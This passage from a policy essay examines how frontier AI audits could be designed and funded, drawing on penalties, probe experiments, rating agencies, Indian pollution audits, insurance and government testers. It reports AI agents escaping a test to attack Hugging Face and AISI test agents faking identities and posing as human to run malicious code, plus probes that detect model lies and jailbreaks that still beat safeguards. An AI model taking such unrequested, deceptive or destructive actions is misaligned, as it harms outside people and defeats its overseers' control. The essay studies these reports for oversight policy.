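Das and colleagues also show that raising penalties or making audits cheaper never reduces welfare. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve its checks and claimants will behave as before. This seems to contradict the case for moderate penalties only because they assume that audits never accuse an honest claimant, so a harsh penalty falls only on liars. They also don't model frontier developers, who are so few that they might coordinate more easily than thousands of benefit claimants could.

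### Deeper audits or more of them

The formula multiplies the audit rate by the detection rate, so a regulator can get the same deterrence from a few good audits or many weaker ones. If only the auditor's fee mattered, a better audit would be worth buying if it raised the detection rate by a larger factor than the price.

Suppose a \$450,000 audit detects half of dangerous models and a \$1 million audit detects 85%. The prices fall within the ranges that Brundage and colleagues estimate for AAL-1 and AAL-2, but nobody has measured the detection rates. With the \$800 million penalty, the auditor needs to spend an average of \$180,000 per report of safety on the cheaper audits or \$235,000 on the deeper ones. But if each audit also causes \$10 million of expected false-alarm losses, the total cost per report is \$4.2 million with the cheaper audits and \$2.6 million with the deeper ones. The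 deeper audits then cost less because the auditor needs fewer of them and so has fewer chances to hold back a safe model by mistake. Their advantage would be larger if deeper access also reduced the rate of false alarms, as Charnock and colleagues expect.

What makes an audit better is partly an empirical question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit while varying three things the auditor might have:

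- Access ranged from the model's final output to progressively more of its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output.
- Data meant the number of queries or transcripts the auditor could use.
- Compute meant the size of the auditor's own tool, a small neural network called a probe that learned to do the audit.

Each combination was run 64 times to map which ones performed equally well. Where a combination with little access did as well as one with a lot, the auditor could make up for limited access with something else.

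The first audit measured unfairness by estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes for this audit. Going from four queries to 100 reduced the estimate's error by 0.04–0.10, at least for larger probes. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02–0.10, and more access by only 0.01–0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs already has the information.

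In the second audit, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible, and the auditor had to spot the substitution. Goyal and colleagues measured the auditor's success with AUROC, the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

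An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the size of its probe. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first hidden layer added 0.05. With this access, more queries helped the auditor, up to about 100 per model. A developer can easily fake a yes-or-no prediction but would find it harder to fake a consistent set of internal calculations.

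In the third audit, a probe had to tell whether replies from four openly available language models, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, were lies. The probe was trained on cases where the model was instructed to deceive the user about simple facts.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Access to one layer therefore helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Scores varied widely between models. An auditor who read only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral.

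The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, where a model under pressure gives a different answer from its normal one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training data often made the probes slightly worse on new lies, probably because they learned features specific to the lies in their training data.

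A regulator could easily overestimate its auditors for this reason. Suppose it measures a detection rate of 85% on known problems and uses that rate and the \$800 million penalty to set the audit rate at 24%. If the true detection rate for new problems is 50%, a false report costs developers about \$118 million on average, well below the \$200 million they save by lying. The regulator would have no obvious sign of this, because its auditors would still do well when tested on known problems.

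Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and compute together for each audit goal, and that an auditor refused one might negotiate for more of another. This seems reasonable for checking statistics about a model's outputs when the auditor trusts the developer, but much weaker when the auditor suspects tampering, because no amount of data compensated for seeing only the final prediction. A developer with something to hide would therefore have reason to offer more queries instead of deeper access.

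The numbers don't transfer to frontier audits. Two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers with five inputs, the third used benchmark data, and none was designed to elicit a dangerous capability. A better-designed probe might also do better with the same resources. The probes had at most 200,000 parameters, so the results don't show how much computing power an auditor would need to test a frontier model properly.

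### When India doubled its inspections

The best field evidence on inspection frequency comes from factories. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator's staff normally decided which plants to visit, but the experiment assigned the extra inspections at random within the group.

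According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty, the programme guaranteed each of these plants one inspection in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each of the next three, which averages about three a year. An environmental engineer and a scientist carried out each inspection.

With the extra inspections, the plants complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. They found that the regulator, left to itself, inspected half of all plants less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

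Penalties help explain the difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that enforcement imposed significant costs mainly on extreme polluters. The extra inspections were random and so less likely to reach these polluters, which is why they cost a plant about half as much, on average, as ordinary inspections. In terms of the formula, the experiment raised *a* for plants whose *F* was close to zero.

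The regulator achieved this with poor information about pollution, though Duflo and colleagues estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An auditor can therefore benefit from choosing where to look even if it doesn't know which developer is hiding something. Rough clues, such as a large training run or an employee's complaint, might be enough.

The comparison with AI has limits because there are many factories but few frontier developers, so an auditor could visit every developer. It would mostly have to choose which models, teams and dangers to examine at each one. Developers are also probably better than factory managers at working out what attracts an auditor's attention, and, as Burnat and Davidson's model shows, they may then neglect everything else. Making some audits random would make that harder, provided that the penalties are large enough to matter whatever is audited.

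### What an audit takes, and when to start a new one

The prices from Brundage and colleagues are estimates, but some real audits indicate how much work is involved. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days, or about 18 days of work on site. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the incident. It covered seven questions agreed beforehand, the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. This was a small effort even compared with an AAL-1 audit, which would last weeks or months.

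Models also change quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of roughly 110 days between major releases. At that pace, an annual audit would miss two out of three releases, and a four-month audit would end after the next model was out. The paper is about internal auditors, who report to the company's own board, but outside auditors have the same problem.

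Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different parts of a developer's work on different schedules. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people discover new ways around its safeguards and the developer replaces it. Model audits also cost the most and delay releases the most. Access controls, logging and monitoring change more slowly, and the rules about who can stop a release change more slowly still. An auditor could review those rules once a year and spend most of its effort on the models. They also consider continuous auditing, which would keep the findings current but burden the developer's staff more.

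A fixed schedule alone would leave gaps, so some events should also trigger an audit. Public release is the easiest to observe, and a developer that wants to launch has a reason to cooperate. But auditing only at release would miss the models a company keeps for itself and encourage it to keep more of them, so wide internal use should also trigger an audit. Gomez and colleagues warn that a full audit may not be feasible for models that change rapidly before release. In that case, the auditor could check the controls around those models, such as limits on who can use them and monitoring for misbehavior.

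A jump in capability is a good reason for a new audit, but it is hard to write into a rule because the developer usually measures the jump first. If a high score triggers an audit, the developer has another reason not to test thoroughly. A threshold based on training compute would be harder to manipulate if the auditor could track that compute, as in an AAL-3 audit, but it would miss improvements that come from better tools or from training methods that need less compute.

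Rules that require an audit after an incident also need to define "incident" carefully. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger mandatory reporting in California. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents that broke in had escaped from a test. If an audit rule used the same definition, a developer's model could break out of its test environment and attack another company without the developer having to let an auditor in.

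## Who pays the auditor, and what the payment does

The audit formula assumes that an auditor that finds a danger reports it, but an auditor that would lose something by reporting it may not. Suppose audits detect 85% of dangerous models, but the auditor doesn't report 40% of the dangers it finds. Developers then face a detection rate of only 51%, so a deep audit deters them only as much as a shallow one would. With the \$800 million penalty, the required audit rate rises from 24% to 39%.

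An auditor's incentives depend largely on who can cut off its funding, and that is often not the party that ultimately bears the cost. A developer that pays for its own audits recovers some of the cost through higher prices and takes the rest out of profits. If the government collected the same sum as a levy, the split would probably be similar. Moving from a fee to a levy therefore changes the auditor's incentives much more than it changes who bears the cost.

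| Source of money | Who can withdraw it | What the auditor fears | Who finally bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | The audited developer | Losing the client | That developer's investors and customers |
| Compulsory levy into a pool | The legislature or the pool's managers | Displeasing the managers; industry lobbying against the levy | Investors and customers of all developers |
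| General taxation | The government of the day | Budget cuts and political displeasure | Taxpayers |
| Donations | Each donor | Donors losing interest or disagreeing | Donors, and taxpayers where gifts are deductible |
| Insurers | The insurer | Missing a danger that leads to a claim | Developers' investors and customers, through premiums |

### The developer as client

A developer that chooses its auditor can shop for a lenient one, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose four auditors each have an independent 50% chance of flagging a borderline model. If the developer asks all four for a preliminary view before hiring one, it has a 94% chance of finding at least one that sees no problem.

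Repeat business gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" A developer with a major release about every 110 days needs about three audits a year. If an unwelcome finding ends the relationship, an auditor that makes \$200,000 on each audit would lose \$3 million over five years. For honesty to be more profitable, the auditor's stake (R), its average loss from missing or hiding a danger, has to be larger than that. If only one hidden danger in ten ever comes to light, the auditor has to lose more than \$30 million for each exposed case, which may be more than a small evaluator owns.

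The audit fee may also be worth less than the other benefits a developer can offer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that an evaluator's staff may hold shares in a developer or hope to work there later.

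Frontier AI already has relationships of this sort. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a large consulting firm, to embed staff from its AI business Faculty, and the two companies have had a commercial partnership since December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside evaluators, for more than \$5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but a client that might one day buy its auditor can offer it more than a fee. None of this shows that Accenture or Goodfire has softened a finding.

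Some evaluators defend taking fees. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market price until the field develops better mechanisms. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluations. These rules deal with bribes and side contracts, but they can't do much about an evaluator's incentive to please a client who may otherwise go elsewhere next time, because that incentive exists even if no contract mentions it.

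Anthropic said in a blog post that it would fund Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, CNBC reported.

### Credit ratings before 2008

The usual reply to these worries is that an auditor depends on its reputation, as credit-rating agencies argued about themselves for decades. A certificate from an auditor nobody trusts is worthless to the client, and an auditor that misleads people can end up in court.

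Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until about 1970, investors paid for the grades by subscribing to the agencies' manuals. The agencies then began charging the borrowers. One possible reason, given in White's *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), is that the spread of photocopiers let investors copy a manual instead of buying it. From 1975, American financial rules also relied on grades from officially recognised agencies, so borrowers needed a grade whether or not investors found it informative.

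In ordinary corporate bonds, a rating agency had thousands of clients and could risk annoying any one of them. Most mortgage securities, however, came from a small number of investment banks, which constantly brought new deals and could go to a rival agency if they disliked a grade. The banks bundled home loans and sold claims on the payments in layers, and the layers first in line for repayment usually got the top grade, AAA. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011) found that Moody's revenue from such products grew from \$199 million in 2000 to \$887 million in 2006, or 44% of its total revenue. In 2006, Moody's gave AAA grades to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them.

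That record doesn't by itself prove that the fees were to blame. The agencies also used models that badly underestimated a nationwide fall in house prices, and an agency funded by subscriptions could have made the same mistake.

Better evidence on payment comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging borrowers first, and S&P followed for corporate bonds in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its grades were higher on average. After S&P switched, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's grades rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had the most to gain from being generous. The study covers a quiet period in a simple market, so it provides little evidence of how large the problem was in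 2006, but it comes close to isolating the effect of who pays.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs, which are securities built from other debts. One leading agency often gave AAA grades to a larger share of a deal than its own main model supported, and the deals with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch gained market share and competition increased, grades from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default.

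*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) offers an explanation for why reputation failed to keep rating agencies honest. In its model, an agency stays honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If most of its income comes from those products, the agency builds up trust and then exploits it by giving lax ratings while profits are high.

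S&P agreed to pay \$1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's \$864 million in 2017, to settle claims by American authorities over their pre-crisis grades. But the people who approved those grades in 2006 could have earned a decade of bonuses before the settlements. The agencies had also long argued, with some success, that free-speech law protected their grades as opinions.

Frontier AI looks more like mortgage securities than corporate bonds. The clients are few and large, the product is hard to understand, and the failures that matter most are rare, so a lenient auditor could keep a good reputation for years.

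### A pool of money in Gujarat

The best test of an alternative comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, whose environmental regulator also took part in the inspection experiment. The state required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 of these plants at random. The 240 control plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the rules changed in four ways over two years:

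1. The experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor's money came from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came closer to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. False readings tended to be just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors knew they needed to report a passing result.

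Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. Many audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The improvement therefore came from changed incentives, not from better auditors replacing worse ones.

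The experiment can't show that pooled payment by itself makes auditors honest, because every treated plant got random assignment, the pool and the repeat measurements together. Auditors may have become honest because the plant could no longer dismiss them, because the fee now covered the work, or because someone might check their work. Only the accuracy bonus was added later, and other things could also have changed between the two years. The bond study gives some independent reason to think that payment matters on its own. Even so, a regulator that used the pool without the repeat measurements would be relying on an arrangement the experiment didn't test.

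### A market with few developers and few auditors

Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar pool for AI. Leading developers would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly \$10–50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the pool, which would select and pay the auditors. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate, \$10 million would buy up to ten AAL-2 audits a year, so a pool of this size could cover every major model.

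The plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the companies together, but doesn't require them to pay. With five equal contributors, any one could cut the budget by a fifth by leaving. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, although with so few companies paying, they could easily lobby together to lower it. Capital spending is also an awkward base for a levy, because some developers rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. A levy on all computing spending would be harder to avoid.

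Random assignment is also somewhat less effective here, because perhaps two or three organisations can competently test a frontier model for a particular danger, whereas Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure smoke. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Koivula and Tlaie want auditors to rotate so that they don't become dependent on one company, but an AAL-3 auditor has to stay for years to get to know the company it audits. With so few auditors, a regulator can't rotate them often and also keep them in place long enough to learn.

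Repeat checks would be harder to interpret too. With hundreds of plants, a regulator can soon tell a lenient auditor from an unlucky one. But an honest auditor that detects 85% of dangerous models and examines five of them in a year will miss at least one 56% of the time, so a single miss proves little. The regulator could get more evidence by giving auditors models in which it had planted dangers itself, much as Taylor and colleagues did in their auditing games.

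Under a pool, a developer can still obstruct an auditor it dislikes by answering questions slowly or granting less access next time. A factory has less control, because it can't do much to stop an engineer from measuring its chimney. Gujarat also had a regulator that could penalise plants once the truth came out. A better way of paying auditors won't make a model safer if a truthful report has no consequences.

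### What to reward

When someone other than the developer pays for an audit, they still have to decide what to pay for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) explains why rewarding auditors for every danger they catch could ruin the market for audits.

In one model based on evolutionary game theory, players gradually copy whichever strategies have been earning more. AI companies race against each other and can go faster by skipping safety precautions, at the risk of a disaster. Private auditors choose whether to invest in catching companies that do this. Some companies always behave safely, some never do, and some behave safely only when they face a good auditor. The government decides how to reward the auditors.

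If payment rewards auditors only for catching misconduct, companies that behave under good auditors and misbehave under poor ones cause a problem. Good auditors have nothing to catch and earn nothing, while poor auditors catch some of these companies and collect the reward. Good auditors then go out of business or stop trying.

The audit model's figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the auditor examines 30% of the models that developers call safe. At that rate, developers gain by lying if the audits detect 50% of dangers, but not if they detect 85%. Suppose also that one model in five is dangerous, developers know their auditor's detection rate, and the auditor earns \$10 million for each catch.

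- An auditor doing the \$450,000 audits faces developers who lie. It catches a dangerous model in one audit out of ten, earns \$1 million per audit on average, and makes a profit of \$550,000.
- An auditor doing the \$1 million audits faces developers who tell the truth. It catches nobody and loses \$1 million every time.

A larger reward only widens the gap.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government rewards auditors unless it discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In the example, suppose the government pays \$1.2 million for every audit and takes back R for each miss. The careful auditor makes \$200,000. The careless one saves \$550,000 on the work but misses a dangerous model in one audit out of ten, so it earns less on average than the careful one if R is above \$5.5 million. If the government discovers only half of the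 misses, R has to exceed \$11 million. Both amounts are far larger than the \$1.2 million fee, so withholding the fee alone would not be enough.

The scheme therefore needs someone to look for misses, which was the engineers' job in Gujarat. The Gujarat bonus also had the advantage of rewarding accuracy on clean plants as well as dirty ones. A penalty for misses gives an auditor little reason to stay careful when all its clients behave well, because there are no dangers to miss. Pay that depended on the accuracy of every reading would still give it a reason.

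Vigilant incentives can lead to over-regulation. They can still push companies into expensive precautions when the modelled risk of disaster is low enough that society would gain from faster development. An auditor that is penalised for misses but not for false alarms also has a reason to be too strict, because flagging anything doubtful protects it. In the audit model, each safe model held back costs \$200 million, none of which falls on the auditor. Penalising false alarms as well would help if someone could establish afterwards that the model had been safe.

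### The case for public money

Some of an auditor's work benefits people who will never pay for it. A good test of a model's biological weapons skills is useful to every developer, government and insurer, and to everyone the weapons might kill. Economists call such a test a public good and expect private buyers to fund too little of this work.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, formalise the point for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Let V(B) be the value to society of a benchmark with validity B, and C(I) the cost of investing I in it. Society does best where the last dollar of investment adds a dollar of value:

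$$V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I)$$

The maker of the test captures only a share α of the value, so it stops where

$$\alpha\,V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I)$$

Because the maker captures only a share α of the value its investment creates, it invests too little. The size of the shortfall depends on numbers that Esposito and Zhang don't estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that investing I million dollars creates a value of 20√I million. The investment with the largest net benefit to society would be \$100 million. A maker that captures 30% of the value would invest only \$9 million, and about half of that net benefit would be lost.

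Tests also need money after they are built. A question tells strong models apart only if its difficulty is close to what the best of them can do. As models improve, some questions become too easy to be informative, others leak into training data, and fewer experts are able to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang mention SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models passed human performance within 18 months of its release. They recommend sustained public or quasi-public investment in secret pools of questions, managed through open procedures.

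The argument for public funding is strongest for shared tests and basic research. An audit of one developer's model also benefits that developer, which can show the result to customers, so there is less reason for the public to pay for all of it. Taxpayers might reasonably resent paying for checks on some of the richest companies in the world. If audits were free, developers would also have no reason to consider the cost of auditing another model.

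Governments can be unreliable payers too. The legislature can cut an auditor's annual budget in a bad year, or after the auditor embarrasses someone important. The government may also not want strict audits. According to CNBC, President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave companies to their own devices. An auditor that depends on such a government does not have to fear developers, but it may still learn which findings the government does not want.

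### When fees pay for a public regulator

Paying the fee to a public agency seems to avoid these problems, because the industry bears the cost but no company chooses who examines its product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked this way since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In fiscal 2025, a company paid about \$4.3 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, whatever the FDA decided. Fees supply roughly two-thirds of the agency's budget for human drugs.

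The companies can't withdraw their fees if an FDA reviewer rejects a drug, but the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next version with the industry. In return for the money, the FDA commits to review deadlines, so the industry gets faster reviews, if not favourable decisions.

Researchers disagree about whether this made drugs less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approvals under the act saved 140,000–310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs. Both results could be right, because a deadline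 can cause some bad approvals and still do more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner.

The balance might be worse for frontier AI. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it, but a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public. A law that funded AI audits through fees could leave out negotiated deadlines, or apply them only to routine cases.

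Fees don't remove the legislature's power either. During the 43-day federal shutdown in late 2025, the FDA could keep reviewing drugs with fees left over from earlier years, but it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee, because Congress had not authorised it to collect that year's fees.

### Donors and investors

Most specialist evaluators aren't waiting for governments to decide who should pay. METR, for example, relies mainly on donations from supporters including The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also gets some public money from the UK's AI Security Institute and from a small contract with the European AI Office. Its first large grant was part of the roughly \$38 million that the Audacious Project, a group of donors, committed to METR and the research organisation RAND in 2024 (RAND, 2024).

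METR has since announced commitments of around \$71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of \$13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. It made the announcement in August 2026. METR may not have received all of this money yet, and the sum has to cover research as well as audits. Even so, METR now seems to need researchers more than donations. Barnes has described fundraising as a constraint mainly because METR competes for staff with AI companies that pay very well.

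Refusing fees from AI companies didn't remove all of METR's conflicts of interest. Barnes says it was once willing to take donations from developers' employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But it still relies on free use of developers' models, which a developer could withdraw more easily than a foundation could cancel a grant.

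AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on standards for AI audits, sets a different limit on whose money it accepts. It told Fortune in January 2026 that it had raised \$7.5 million towards a goal of \$13 million. Its funders included the foundation Coefficient Giving, the policy non-profit Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, and it had accepted gifts from non-executive employees of frontier developers. Such employees may know better than anyone why audits are necessary, but many own shares whose value an unfavourable audit could reduce.

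An auditor with many donors depends less on any one of them, which is why METR's *Why donate?* stresses the range of its donors. But donors can change their minds at the same time, for example after a stock market crash or when another cause becomes fashionable, and nobody can make them fund dull repeat audits. Donations also spare developers a cost that their own products create.

Testing companies can also raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a \$40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, CNBC reported. Investors will eventually expect a return, so such a company has to sell to someone. If its customers are mainly businesses choosing a model to buy, its incentives may be quite good, because those businesses want to know about a model's faults. It will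 face the same temptations as the rating agencies if developers become its main customers.

### Insurers that pay for their own mistakes

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has republished, objects to current proposals for licensed private auditors because developers would typically still select and pay them. It suggests requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. The insurer would pay for some of the harm a model causes, so it would have a financial interest in an accurate audit of how dangerous the model is.

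Suppose an insurer covers \$1 billion of damage from a model, and an audit followed by better safeguards would lower the chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer would save \$10 million on average, so it would be willing to pay \$1 million for the audit. It bears the loss if the auditor misses a danger, and if the auditor exaggerates one, it asks for too high a premium and may lose the customer to a rival. A developer can shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer must pay the claims if it underestimates the risk.

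LawAI argues that insurers become private regulators for commercial reasons. They want to lower premiums to attract customers, and once they have issued a policy, they profit from any further reduction in risk. Car insurers, for example, pay for safety training and for devices that monitor how people drive.

Car insurers see enough accidents to learn which precautions work, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so an insurer could collect premiums for years before discovering that they were too low. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, without insurers ever building the means to verify their clients' security. This evidence is mostly about businesses that use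 AI, and an insurer could afford to examine the few frontier developers more closely. It still suggests that insurers would often rather charge for a risk than investigate it.

The insurer also has a financial stake only in the losses it covers. If a dangerous model could do \$100 billion of harm (H) and the policy pays at most \$1 billion, the insurer would bear at most 1% of that harm. Victims or taxpayers would bear the rest, and a developer that expects the government to help pay has less reason to buy more cover than the law requires.

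Trout (2024) proposes that the government take the insurer's place for disasters of this size. Developers of models above a set threshold would have to join a public indemnity programme and pay fees based on the risk they create. The government could then adjust their incentives directly. It would need its own auditors to set the fees, and politicians might keep them low for a favoured industry. Trout concedes that the financial argument doesn't extend to existential risks, because a government couldn't pay for those either.

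## Audits run by government

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to find out what frontier models can do before the public gets them. It is now the best-funded government agency that regularly tests such models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Taxpayers fund it, so no developer can cut its budget, but developers decide whether to give AISI access to their models.

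### One British test, from request to report

AISI gets models before release through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It can't require developers to hand over a model, so every test needs the developer's consent.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) remove many of the restrictions that a model's public version would have and give the model difficult tasks, such as finding flaws in software, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

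In August 2026, AISI disclosed that routine cybersecurity tests of AI agents had gone wrong. The agents ran on non-public versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Indian Express reported that agents on both models had taken harmful actions nobody had asked for. In the worst case, an agent created fake online identities and posed as a human to get approval to run malicious code on a live website. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the actions failed and that AISI stopped them quickly. Eastern Eye reported that the researchers halted one exercise after about an hour.

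This looks like a case of shared ignorance, because the developers apparently hadn't expected the behaviour either. A developer has good reason to cooperate with a tester who might find something it missed, but much less if it already knows about a danger and wants to hide it. Under a voluntary agreement, it can refuse the test or allow too little time.

The tests also put outsiders at risk. AISI said that some agents had aimed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations. Public auditors, like developers, can make mistakes in containing a model.

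AISI shares its findings with the developer, which can then strengthen the safeguards before release, but the public sees less. AISI described the August incidents in a blog post, and it publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report that pools results from many models. The first edition drew on two years of tests. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. Readers can use pooled results to follow the whole field, but not to check whether one developer's claims about one model are true.

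If a developer ignores the findings, AISI can't block the release. It can warn ministers and other agencies or publish the findings, but a developer that dislikes the publicity could refuse the next test. AISI therefore has some of the same reasons to be tactful as a private auditor that wants to keep a client, even though its staff are paid whether or not the developer cooperates.

AISI also can't impose the safeguards (s) or the penalty (F) from the audit model. If AISI catches a developer hiding a danger, only customers, investors or other authorities can penalize the developer, which may lose nothing if they never hear about the finding.

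### What three governments can demand

In September 2026, AISI temporarily lost access to some new models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

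On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

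These agreements are also voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI.

Other parts of the American government can stop a model. In 2026, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that these tests had little influence on the decision. CAISI had no power over the model itself, and the administration didn't have to use its results.

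CAISI's position has since become less certain. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By early November, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). None of these reported changes gives it the power to require developers to provide a model.

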